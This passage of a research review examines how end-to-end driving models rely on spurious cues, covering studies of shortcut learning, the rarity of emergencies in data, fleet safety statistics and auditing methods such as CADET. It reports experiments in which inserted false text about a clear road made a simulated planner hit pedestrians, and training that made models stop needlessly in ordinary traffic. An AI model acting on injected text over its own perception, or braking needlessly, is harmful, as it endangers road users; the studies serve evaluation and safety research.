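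In the closed-loop runs with the stopped car, the correction cut contacts from 13 of 24 to none, and the car typically stopped about 18 metres short. The correction was always active in these runs and used the exact position, so they did not test whether a car could determine on its own when to brake. When applied to the reconstructed drives, the estimates from CARLA no longer distinguished scenes with a hazard from those without. Refitting them on reconstructed scenes helped, but they still confused a stopped car with a moving one ahead. A correction with that fault would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

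The reasoning text did not solve this problem. In one test, using it as an additional trigger raised the share of hazards detected from 71% to 87%, but also raised false stops from 11% to 18%. Adding it to the team's better visual detector increased hazard detection by only 0.9 percentage points and false alarms by 16.7 points. The text also doesn't include distances in metres.

These results make a binding gap the best explanation for Alpamayo-1.5's behaviour in the test scenes, but they have limits. All the hazards were artificial, and CARLA does not look like the real roads on which NVIDIA trained the model. The share of paths that enter an obstacle is not a crash rate. Cercola and colleagues also report that in 21.5% of recorded scenes all six uncorrected paths entered an obstacle, so choosing the best of the six would not have helped there. Elsewhere they say that 2.5% of individual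 paths did so in the recorded scenes with the model's normal camera input. The two figures cannot describe the same set-up. Because the team did not retrain the model, the experiments do not show which part of its training made it depend on speed, though this dependence resembles the copying that earlier planners learned from recorded drivers.

The team made smaller checks on two other models. Senna, which chooses an action in words, decided to slow or stop in 12% of cases both with and without an obstacle, although it often described the stopped vehicle. VaVAM plans from video and does not receive the car's speed. Its paths entered obstacles less often than Alpamayo-1.5's, but in closed loop it collided in the same scenes and at the same rate. When VaVAM received one repeated frame instead of moving video, none of its paths entered an obstacle because they were too short to reach it. None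 of these studies tested Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA's larger successor, which has 34 billion parameters.

### Correct answers and good paths

If a model's reasoning guides its driving, models that identify causes correctly should tend to plan better paths. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CausalDriveBench* with ten driving models and three general vision-language models. They sorted the visible objects in scenes from nuScenes into three groups. An active object, such as a green light, is affecting the car now. A dormant object, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, could affect it within half a second. A distractor, such as a car parked on the shoulder, has no plausible effect. The benchmark has 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red.

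The general model Cosmos-Reason-2 scored highest, at 70.6%, and the best driving model reached 69.3%. Alpamayo-1.5, which is built on Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 36.9%, below the 45.8% expected from random guessing. Its score may be low partly because the benchmark counted any answer in the wrong format as an error. Chembu and colleagues attribute the drop in scores from general to driving models to training that rewards reasoning for leading to the recorded path rather than for being correct. However, they could compare only four driving models with the general models they were built on.

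Across the 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1. UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. With only 13 models, the result is consistent with true correlations from about −0.6 to 0.5, so it rules out a very strong link but not a moderate one.

The researchers also described a change to the scene, such as a light turning red, and asked for a new path. Some models hardly changed their paths, some swerved wildly, and others stopped. The images still showed the original scene, so a model that gives its cameras priority over a written claim would do badly in this test, but that priority may be what a driver wants. The correct paths were also synthetic, because nobody can record what a driver would have done in a different scene.

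### Replacing the text

Researchers have tested whether a model's text affects its own path by replacing the text and keeping the images and ego history the same. A correlation between models cannot show whether the text has this effect.

*VLADriveBench*, by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues from Uber (2026), found in CARLA simulations that inserted text can greatly affect a driving model's plans. On an empty road, inserting text about a stopped car into Alpamayo-1.5 shortened the distance it planned to travel over two seconds by 0.39 metres on average. An inserted instruction to accelerate lengthened the distance by 0.08 metres. The small changes added up in closed loop, and after 5.9 seconds of repeated planning with the false text, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal.

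They then placed a real obstacle on the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs, and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a car blocking the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override the images only when the obstacle is not visually prominent. Mistakes in the text are therefore dangerous, and in the scenarios with a pedestrian in the lane, Alpamayo-1.5's own text named something that was not there 17% to 19% of the time. Alpamayo had not trained on CARLA images, which probably weakened the influence of its cameras, so Nguyen and colleagues treat these effect sizes as an upper limit.

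Another model, ORION, produced text that agreed with its changes of speed far more often than Alpamayo's did, but the meaning of the text had no clear influence on the path. Inserting a text that ORION had produced when braking shortened its paths, but so did inserting the same words in random order, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened them almost twice as much. The text and the path agreed because both depended on the same images.

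Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models on recorded rather than simulated scenes. Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The table gives the remaining average shift in metres, with the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison. The ORION figures come from a different set of recordings.

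| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Text replaced with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Decision rewritten | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

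Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to the meaning of the text, and changing that meaning moved its paths 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. AutoVLA and ORION depended more on whether ordinary text was present than on the decision it stated. The released Alpamayo-R1 did not have the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo-1.5 received. Nguyen and colleagues also found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1, so two studies support NVIDIA's view that this training ties the path more closely to the text.

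Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that the text had given as the reason for an action. The models then stopped mentioning the object, but the new path did not always match the new text. In the unedited scenes, Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side named in its text in only 71 of 155 cases, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo, whose text often describes a small shift within the lane. If the road bends right, the path can end to the right even though the car correctly moved a little to the left.

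The tests of Alpamayo-1.5 seem to disagree, but they used different changes and scenes.

| Study | Change to the text | Scenes | Effect on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cercola and colleagues | Swapped between clips | 120 recorded clips | Smallest of all the inputs tested |
| Manalu and colleagues | Decision changed | 349 recorded events | Average shift of 0.48 to 0.64 m |
| Nguyen and colleagues | False report of a stopped car | Empty simulated road | 0.39 m shorter over two seconds |
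| Chembu and colleagues | Contradictory instructions | One scene | None |

Swapping texts between ordinary clips often replaces one instruction to keep driving with another, so a small effect is unsurprising. A false report of a hazard changes the meaning much more, but it shifted a single plan by less than a metre in both studies that measured the shift in metres. The shift became large only when the false text stayed in place through many rounds of planning.

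The results for the unaltered model are harder to reconcile. Alpamayo-1.5 stopped for every obstacle in trials by Nguyen and colleagues, but in trials by Cercola and colleagues it hit the stopped car in 13 of 24 scenes. Nguyen and colleagues used roads without other traffic and a top speed of about 31 km/h, while Cercola and colleagues used reconstructions of real drives and chose scenes in which only braking would prevent a collision. Neither result gives a failure rate for real roads.

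### Caution without better grounding

Some developers train models on counterfactual reasoning, hoping that considering what would have happened otherwise will teach the models what causes accidents. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) compared training with and without it, using five general vision-language models with one to seven billion parameters. Each model received a driving video, described it, and chose whether to stop, slow down or keep its speed. Before choosing, half of the trained versions also had to write how the accident might have been avoided if its cause had been absent.

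This extra reasoning made all five models better at recognising when to stop and worse at recognising when to keep going. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 45.7% when the right answer was to stop, but fell from 59.3% to 45.1% when it was to change nothing. Further reinforcement learning did not remove the shift in the two models that received it. In normal videos without accidents, three versions of Qwen with counterfactual reasoning chose to stop or slow down 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 12% to 25% for versions without it. In a test that contained only hazards, much of this shift would have looked like an improvement.

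Two tests suggest that the caution did not come from a better understanding of the scene. In the first, the image regions the models relied on overlapped no better with the object that caused the accident. In the second, the researchers masked parts of the video before the collision. Qwen with counterfactual reasoning changed its decision in 52% of cases when the mask covered the cause, 55% when it covered an irrelevant object and 52% when it covered the background. Human viewers changed theirs mostly when the cause was masked. Without counterfactual reasoning, Qwen changed its decision in about 46% of cases for all three masks, so the extra reasoning neither created this lack of selectivity nor fixed it. The models may also have changed their decisions simply because the masks looked unfamiliar.

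Oh and Lee call the effect a linguistic shortcut, but the mechanism is unclear, because in their follow-up test adding neutral text to a normal video caused more needless stops than adding text about hazards. They also trained a planner on an existing set of counterfactual driving data. The share of its paths that moved at least 0.3 metres sideways fell from 8.9% to 3.1% overall, and from 17.9% to 6.0% in scenes where the recorded driver had moved sideways. Most driving in nuScenes is straight, so such a planner could have a lower average error and still be less likely to steer around an obstacle. Oh and Lee did not test specialised driving models such as Alpamayo, and most of their experiments measured a choice between three actions instead of a path.

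## Why the error stays hidden until an emergency

The planners described so far could copy the car's past motion, or react too little to an obstacle, and still match recorded driving closely. This is partly because developers usually score them with measures that average over all the driving in a dataset, and emergencies make up a tiny part of it.

### One frame in 60,000

Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours of driving, recorded at 10 frames a second, with 20 emergencies of three seconds each. The emergencies fill 600 of 36 million frames, or one in 60,000. If a model's brake value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is wrong by 1 in all 600 frames, its average error rises by about 0.000017. If the average error on the other frames is 0.01, reducing that error by 0.2% more than offsets the increase. Behaviour cloning minimises average error, so a model that never brakes in an emergency would score better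 than one that does if it were slightly more accurate in ordinary traffic.

Training also uses small batches of frames, and Codevilla and colleagues drew 120 at random for each batch. If one frame in 60,000 shows an emergency, only about one batch in 500 would include one, and the other 119 frames in that batch would also affect the parameters.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, give this problem its name: critical events are so rare that most of the data contain little information about them. In a 2022 version of the paper, Liu and Feng work out the effect on training. An optimiser decides how to change the parameters by averaging a contribution, the gradient, from each example. Let ρ be the share of examples that are critical, and suppose that the contributions of all the others average to zero. Setting those others to zero then leaves the expected result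 unchanged but removes a great deal of noise:

variance using all examples ≥ (variance using critical examples only) / ρ

When ρ is one in 60,000, the estimate from all the frames has at least 60,000 times the variance, so the optimiser needs at least 60,000 times as many examples to reach the same precision. Liu and Feng illustrate this with a ρ of one in a million.

The factor 1/ρ is a rough guide, because its two assumptions may not hold at the same time. The first, that ordinary frames contribute nothing on average, holds only once the model has learned ordinary driving. Liu and Feng expect the second, that a single ordinary frame contributes about as strongly as a critical one, to hold mainly at the start of training.

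Training only on crashes would not solve the problem either. Liu and Feng argue that the critical set must also include near misses, so that the model can learn which actions prevented a crash. They add that the set must exclude the uneventful part of each recording.

### Held-out recordings repeat the false cue

Developers normally check a model on recordings kept out of training. Codevilla and colleagues used two hours of driving and stopped training when the model's error on that driving began to rise. At 20 emergencies per 1,000 hours, a two-hour sample has a 96% chance of containing none. A longer sample would contain some, but ordinary driving would still account for most of the score.

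A larger problem is that held-out recordings from the same fleet contain the same false correlations. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. A doctor may have known something that the photograph did not show, so the most accurate model on those photographs has to use the ink, although a new patient's skin would have none.

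The driver's recent braking can reveal a hazard that the driver saw and the camera did not, so it helps a model predict what the driver does next. Removing this input may worsen the validation score even though the car becomes safer. A developer who keeps whichever model scores best on held-out recordings will then choose the one that uses recent braking as a shortcut.

### Situations that careful drivers avoid

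A driver who notices a stopped lorry usually slows down long before braking becomes urgent. Braking gently to a stop from 50 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 48 metres, and the car is down to 32 km/h when it is 20 metres from the lorry. The logs therefore show cars at 32 km/h at that distance, and hardly ever at 50. A car doing 50 km/h could still stop in 20 metres by braking at 4.8 metres per second squared, but a planner trained on the logs would have no example of this harder braking.

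Because of the same habit, the recorded car is already going slower the closer it is to the lorry, so a planner can predict the next speed from the present one without judging the distance. Cercola and colleagues note more generally that in logs the presence of a hazard, the car's motion, the road layout and the driver's behaviour all vary together. Using a strict filter, they found only a handful of frames in nuScenes in which a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed.

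Alpamayo-1.5's paths seldom entered an obstacle on ordinary recordings, so a developer who tested it only on those recordings would have seen little sign of the failures to brake that appeared in simulation.

The way researchers build a dataset can make such omissions worse. The automated driver in Codevilla and colleagues' simulated recordings never changed lanes or overtook, so a model trained on them had no example of steering around a stopped car. The team recorded more than 400 hours and kept 100 after filtering out simulation failures, duplicates and edge cases, though they added noise to the car's controls to vary the recorded situations.

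### Equal scores, different failures

A model can also rely on a false cue when a sound rule would score just as well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models with about the same score on held-out data. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, may then determine which of these models the developer gets.

To test this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had already been trained on a much bigger set of images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

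| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast strongly altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings and positions | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, their accuracy varied about twenty times as much, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was little help in predicting how well it would do. This suggests that the copies had not all learned the same false cue, because then they should have failed to about the same degree.

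However, the unfamiliar images affected these classifiers' accuracy far more than the seed did. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between copies.

The random seed seems to matter more in driving. Codevilla and colleagues trained their planner 12 times and estimated that its success rate varied between runs by 23% in an empty town and 42% in dense traffic. Starting from a network already trained on ordinary photographs reduced the variation to 4% in the empty town but only to 38% in dense traffic, so the runs still differed widely in how well they dealt with other road users.

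After a software update, a retrained planner may match the previous version's validation score but rely on a different shortcut, so the previous version's record in emergencies is only partial evidence of how the new one will behave.

### When familiar cues disagree

In ordinary traffic, several cues tend to point to the same action. As a car approaches a busy crossing, its cameras show painted stripes, people near the kerb and brake lights ahead, and the car is already slowing. A planner that relied on any one of these would usually brake. When a child runs out between parked cars halfway along a street, there are no stripes or brake lights, and the car is moving at a steady speed. The only cue to brake is the child, so a planner that had learned to rely on the other cues would have no reason to brake.

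A scene can be unusual even when every object in it is common. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed signpost, and the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. In the other, a road worker is holding the pole, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. Koopman notes that any respectable training set contains all three objects. It is much less certain to contain both combinations.

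An emergency also leaves little time to correct a wrong first response. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a queue 150 metres ahead can lose three seconds and still have more than 100 metres left to stop. If a person is 28 metres ahead, a delay of 1.5 seconds leaves about 7 metres, and the car hits the person at about 35 km/h even if it then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A planner that copies its own past actions may not correct the wrong response at all.

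Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to help cars with unfamiliar situations, and Koopman considers them essential. But an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a scene. The car also has to request help first, and Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in the cases they have not been trained on.

### What test driving can establish

If recordings contain too few emergencies, a developer can drive until the car has met enough of them. Suppose the car meets a certain hazard n times and fails each time with probability p, independently of the other times. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

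(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the car fails in at most one encounter in 1,000 requires 3,000 encounters without a failure. If the car meets the hazard once every 10,000 km, that takes 30 million km. A single failure raises the distance to about 47 million km.

A car that meets the requirement may also fail this test, which allows no failures in 3,000 encounters. A car that fails on average once in 2,000 encounters, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. A car that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

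In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to overall crash rates. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

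Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough. Kalra and Paddock call this a theoretical minimum, because any real fleet will have some injuries.

These calculations assume that every mile or encounter tests the same system. A fleet of 100 cars, as in Kalra and Paddock's example, would need about ten months to drive 30 million km, so if its developer retrained the software every few months, no single version would complete the distance. Waymo's much larger fleet now covers 30 million km in less than two months, by the company's own mileage totals, but even at that pace the 440 million km without a death would take more than a year. The calculations also assume that the miles or encounters are independent. A thousand encounters with the same roadworks on the same street provide less evidence than a thousand at different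 sites, because whatever cue the planner uses there is likely to be present each time.

### Many kinds of rare event

The 30 million km figure is for one kind of hazard, and there may be a great many. Koopman describes their distribution as heavy-tailed, meaning each event is so unlikely that it is probably missing from the training data, but together they are too common to ignore. He compares training data to a million lottery tickets, which would probably not include a grand prize.

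Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard and a car meets each kind once every 100 million km on average. It then meets a hazard every 10,000 km. After 30 million km of testing it has met about 3,000 hazards, and if it handled them all, the formula correctly gives an upper bound of one in 1,000 for its overall failure rate. But the chance that it has met any particular kind is only 26%. A learned bias that makes the car fail every time at one kind would add only one failure per 10,000 hazards to the overall rate, well within the bound.

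In the example, the kinds are unrelated, which is probably too pessimistic. A planner that brakes properly for a fallen ladder will probably brake for a fallen mattress too. How strongly success with one kind predicts success with another depends on the cue the planner uses, and counting successful encounters does not reveal that cue.

### Fleets with good safety records

The strongest reason to doubt this argument is that driverless cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have over the same distance. In a peer-reviewed study carried out by Waymo, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. They reported that the driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which summarises the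 study, notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Other measures mostly agree. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers did, according to a summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo's cars were compared only with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. The IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but a higher rate than human drivers had in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

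Waymo's own totals, which have not been peer-reviewed, cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
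| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The human figures leave out freeways and include a correction for injury crashes that were not reported to the police. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists, but an error in the correction would have to be enormous to explain differences this large. The fall in pedestrian injuries is also evidence against the idea that these cars commonly fail to brake for people.

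Large fleets also weaken parts of the argument about training. At the rate assumed earlier and an average of 40 km/h, a car would meet an emergency every 2,000 km, so Waymo's 437 million km would contain more than 200,000 of them. A developer could pick out the clips of these emergencies and use them far more often in training. A driverless fleet also records the situations that its own mistakes lead to, which are missing from the logs of careful human drivers.

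More examples help most with a shortcut that many kinds of emergency expose, such as copying past motion, and less when only one rare kind of event separates the false cue from the true one. Waymo's 437 million km would include about 44,000 encounters with a hazard that occurs every 10,000 km, but only 44 with one that occurs every 10 million km. Even if all 44 passed without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%.

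New data may also fail to change what a model does. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. The reason it failed is unknown, but he speculates that end-to-end training makes it hard to determine which examples would correct a bad habit.

A fleet can have an excellent average safety record and still have a specific bias. Waymo's totals imply about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had just over 1,000. If one false cue caused an injury crash every 50 million miles, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would account for about five of the 180. Removing it would improve the overall reduction in injury crashes, compared with human drivers, only from 82% to 83%.

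By the same arithmetic, such a bias would have caused only a small part of the harm so far. The share could grow if the fleet moved to places where the triggering situation is more common. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars in these studies drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand. If the situation were ten times as frequent in a new city, the same fault would cause an injury crash every 5 million miles there, with no change in the software. Investigators could recognise a pattern in five similar crashes if they examined each one, but in the published totals crashes are grouped by type of collision, not by what the planner was responding to.

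## Inspecting a trained model for false dependencies

Researchers cannot tell from test scores or crash counts which cue a planner relies on, so they have tried to find out by examining the trained model. They trace its output back to parts of its input, remove objects one at a time and watch how the plan changes, or break its internal numbers down into recognisable concepts. These methods measure what a model depends on, but a person, or a rule not based on the training data, has to determine whether it should.

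### What a heat map measures

*Attribution methods* give each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. For images, researchers usually display the numbers as a heat map. One common method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in small steps and measures how sensitive the output f is to each pixel i along the way:

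Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores for all the pixels add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. Each score has the pixel's difference from the baseline as a factor, so with a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the model does with it. At night, a person in dark clothing may therefore hardly appear on the map.

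*TuringPAI* (2026) applies this method to the planned paths of a driving model with seven cameras. One version's maps focused more on important objects than another's and gave less weight to sky, buildings and plants, although this varied between cameras. The comparison was by eye, and it does not establish that either version relies on better cues when driving.

Other attribution methods delete parts of the image and run the model again. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, divided the images from six cameras into small regions and searched for the set S that mattered most to the planned path ŷ. A set scores highly if the planner produces nearly the same path from S alone and a very different path without it:

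F(S) = λ₁ ‖ŷ(without S) − ŷ‖ − λ₂ ‖ŷ(S alone) − ŷ‖

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two requirements.

The team then tested whether they could predict a bad plan from how concentrated its map was overall, within each camera's view and across the cameras. On nuScenes recordings, ranking plans by these three measures together put a plan that hit something above one that did not about 77% of the time, for each of three planners. Chance would give 50%, and ranking by the number and layout of objects in the scene gave 55% to 64%. Such a warning could help engineers choose which recordings to examine, but it does not identify the cue. Each map took between about 3 and 21 minutes to compute, depending on the planner.

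### A cue that nobody has named

Engineers who look at a heat map usually do not know what false cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation with classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a false cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They counted a model as dependent on a cue if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if none of the cues moved more than 10%.

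When an image contained the tag, the heat maps marked it for dependent models, but also for normal models, which ignored the tag. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on dependent models and 0.46 to 0.61 on normal ones. For dogs, the ranges were 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81, so the maps barely distinguished a model that used the tag from one that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

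According to *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), Adebayo and others found in 2018 that some attribution methods produce plausible maps even for networks with random parameters. A plausible map is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything sensible.

In a second experiment, 200 people rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. The researchers told some of them about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

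| Explanation shown | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: dependent model | Warned: normal model | Warned: dependent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The heat maps made people somewhat doubtful of the dependent models, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection. The only people who rejected these models had been warned and had seen the concept test. That test measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, so somebody has to think of the hospital tag before they can test for it.

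In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued that these measures are hard to interpret and that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 dependent and 100 normal classifiers on artificial images, then trained another network to tell from an explanation which kind of classifier had produced it. This network was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images when tested on classifiers it had not seen. It did well with heat maps even for images of the affected class that lacked the cue.

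This reply is weaker than it appears because the network learned from 70 classifiers that depended on the same planted cue. A developer searching for an unknown cue would not have such a collection.

Examining many explanations together may help more. A technique called SpRAy groups heat maps and picks out unusual ones. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), it revealed that a classifier used photographers' watermarks to recognise horses. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link a prediction to specific regions of specific training images, and report that this exposed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary attribution missed. Neither technique requires anyone to name the cue first, but a person still has to recognise it as false, which is easier for a watermark than for a building beside a crossing.

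### CADET's score

CADET, the method of Guo and colleagues, replaces that human judgement with a geometric rule. It audits a finished planner without retraining it, whereas CausalVAD requires retraining. The planner must keep a list of the objects it has perceived, with each object's position, speed, type and detection confidence. CADET then treats every object i as follows.

1. It removes the object from the list, runs the planner again and measures how far the planned path moves. Dividing by the largest such change in the frame gives the influence Iᵢ, between 0 and 1.
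2. It estimates the object's physical relevance, ρᵢ = cᵢ × max(πᵢ, τᵢ) × ωᵢ. Here cᵢ is the detection confidence, πᵢ is how much the object and its expected motion overlap the strip of road the car is about to use, and τᵢ is the urgency score based on time to collision. The weight ωᵢ depends on the type of object and is higher for vulnerable road users.
3. It calculates the core score, Iᵢ × (1 − ρᵢ).
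4. It sets the score to zero if ρᵢ is at least 0.6, and flags the object if the score exceeds 0.5.

The full version gives a higher score to an object whose influence changes with conditions such as weather, because unstable influence can also be a sign of a false cue.

A lead vehicle and a roadside mailbox show how the score works. The values below are averages from the team's artificial benchmark for vehicles in or entering the car's path and for mailboxes.

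| Object | Influence | Physical relevance | Core score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 × 0.22 = 0.17 | Set to zero |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.84 × 0.94 = 0.79 | Flagged |

Influence alone would make the mailbox and the lead car look about equally suspicious.

The benchmark has 400 scenes in sun, rain and darkness. Its simple planner brakes for real hazards, but Guo and colleagues also programmed it to brake for two false cues: mailboxes in all conditions and billboards in sunshine. They compared CADET with three simpler ways of flagging objects. In the table, precision is the share of flagged objects that were false cues, recall is the share of false cues that the method flagged, and F1 combines the two.

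| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low physical relevance | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence varies between conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

High influence alone also flagged genuine hazards, and low relevance alone flagged trees that the planner ignored. Combining the two criteria avoided both errors. CADET's F1 stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers added errors to the perceived positions, speeds and confidence.

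However, the benchmark suits the method. The geometric rule identifies the planner's real hazards, and it gives little relevance to most of the false cues because they stand beside the road. An F1 of 0.92 shows that CADET works when its assumptions hold. With other versions of the simple planner, F1 ranged from 0.96 down to 0.61, and was lowest for a planner that relied only weakly on the false cues.

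### Why recordings cannot expose a constant link

The method that compared conditions did worst because it classifies a cue as a true cause if its influence is stable across conditions, and as false if it varies. The mailbox influenced the planner equally in sun, rain and darkness, so the method classified it as a true cause. It also flagged the planner's extra caution around pedestrians at night and around merging cars in the rain, though both responses were sensible.

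As with the façade, no calculation on the recordings can separate a false cue from a true one if the two always occur together. If a mailbox is in view exactly when a person is crossing, then for every condition e, whether weather, city or time of day,

P(brake | mailbox, e) = P(brake | person, e)

The rules "brake for a mailbox" and "brake for a person" therefore have the same error and the same stability across conditions.

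Removing the mailbox from the planner's list shows that the planner uses the mailbox, but it doesn't establish which rule is right either, because the planner would also react to the removal of a real hazard. CADET gets the missing information from geometry, because a fixed object beside the road cannot collide with a car that stays on the road.

### The audit of a real planner

Guo and colleagues also audited SparseDrive, a public end-to-end planner, on 81 nuScenes frames with about 4,000 detected objects. Removing a relevant object changed the planned path by 4.6% on average, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%. The ratio, 9.5 when calculated from the unrounded figures, suggests that SparseDrive responds mostly to relevant objects. But removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 4.8% on average, about as much as removing a typical relevant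 object.

This last comparison probably overstates the problem because it compares the largest effect among roughly 40 irrelevant objects in a frame with the average effect of a relevant one. The largest of 40 values is usually well above their mean even when the differences are noise. A fairer comparison would use the most influential relevant object in the same frame. The audit still shows that some frames contain objects that change the plan although, according to the geometry, they should not matter.

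The team then had the planner ignore the flagged objects. The average distance error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the collision rate from zero to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues argue that such small changes show how insensitive this open-loop test is to what a planner relies on. Their own stability measure improved from 0.887 to 0.896, but on real recordings they had to calculate it with the same relevance rule that guided the removal, so they treat it as an upper bound. They did not run SparseDrive in closed loop, so it remains unknown whether ignoring these objects would prevent a wrong action in an emergency.

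### Objects the geometric rule misjudges

CADET can test only the objects on the planner's list, so it cannot test the effect of removing a person the detector missed. It would also miss the car's own speed, which is the cue behind the copying shortcut, and the façade in Guo and colleagues' own example, unless the planner lists buildings as objects. The method can also miss a dependence spread thinly over many objects. When the researchers added an irrelevant object to their artificial scenes, CADET flagged it 80% of the time. Nearly all the objects it missed had too little influence to reach the threshold.

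The rule can also make the opposite error and flag something that matters. A child standing still between parked cars is outside the car's path and not on a collision course, so the rule gives the child almost no relevance. A planner that sensibly slows for the child could then appear to have learned a false cue, as could one that slows for a parked van hiding a crossing.

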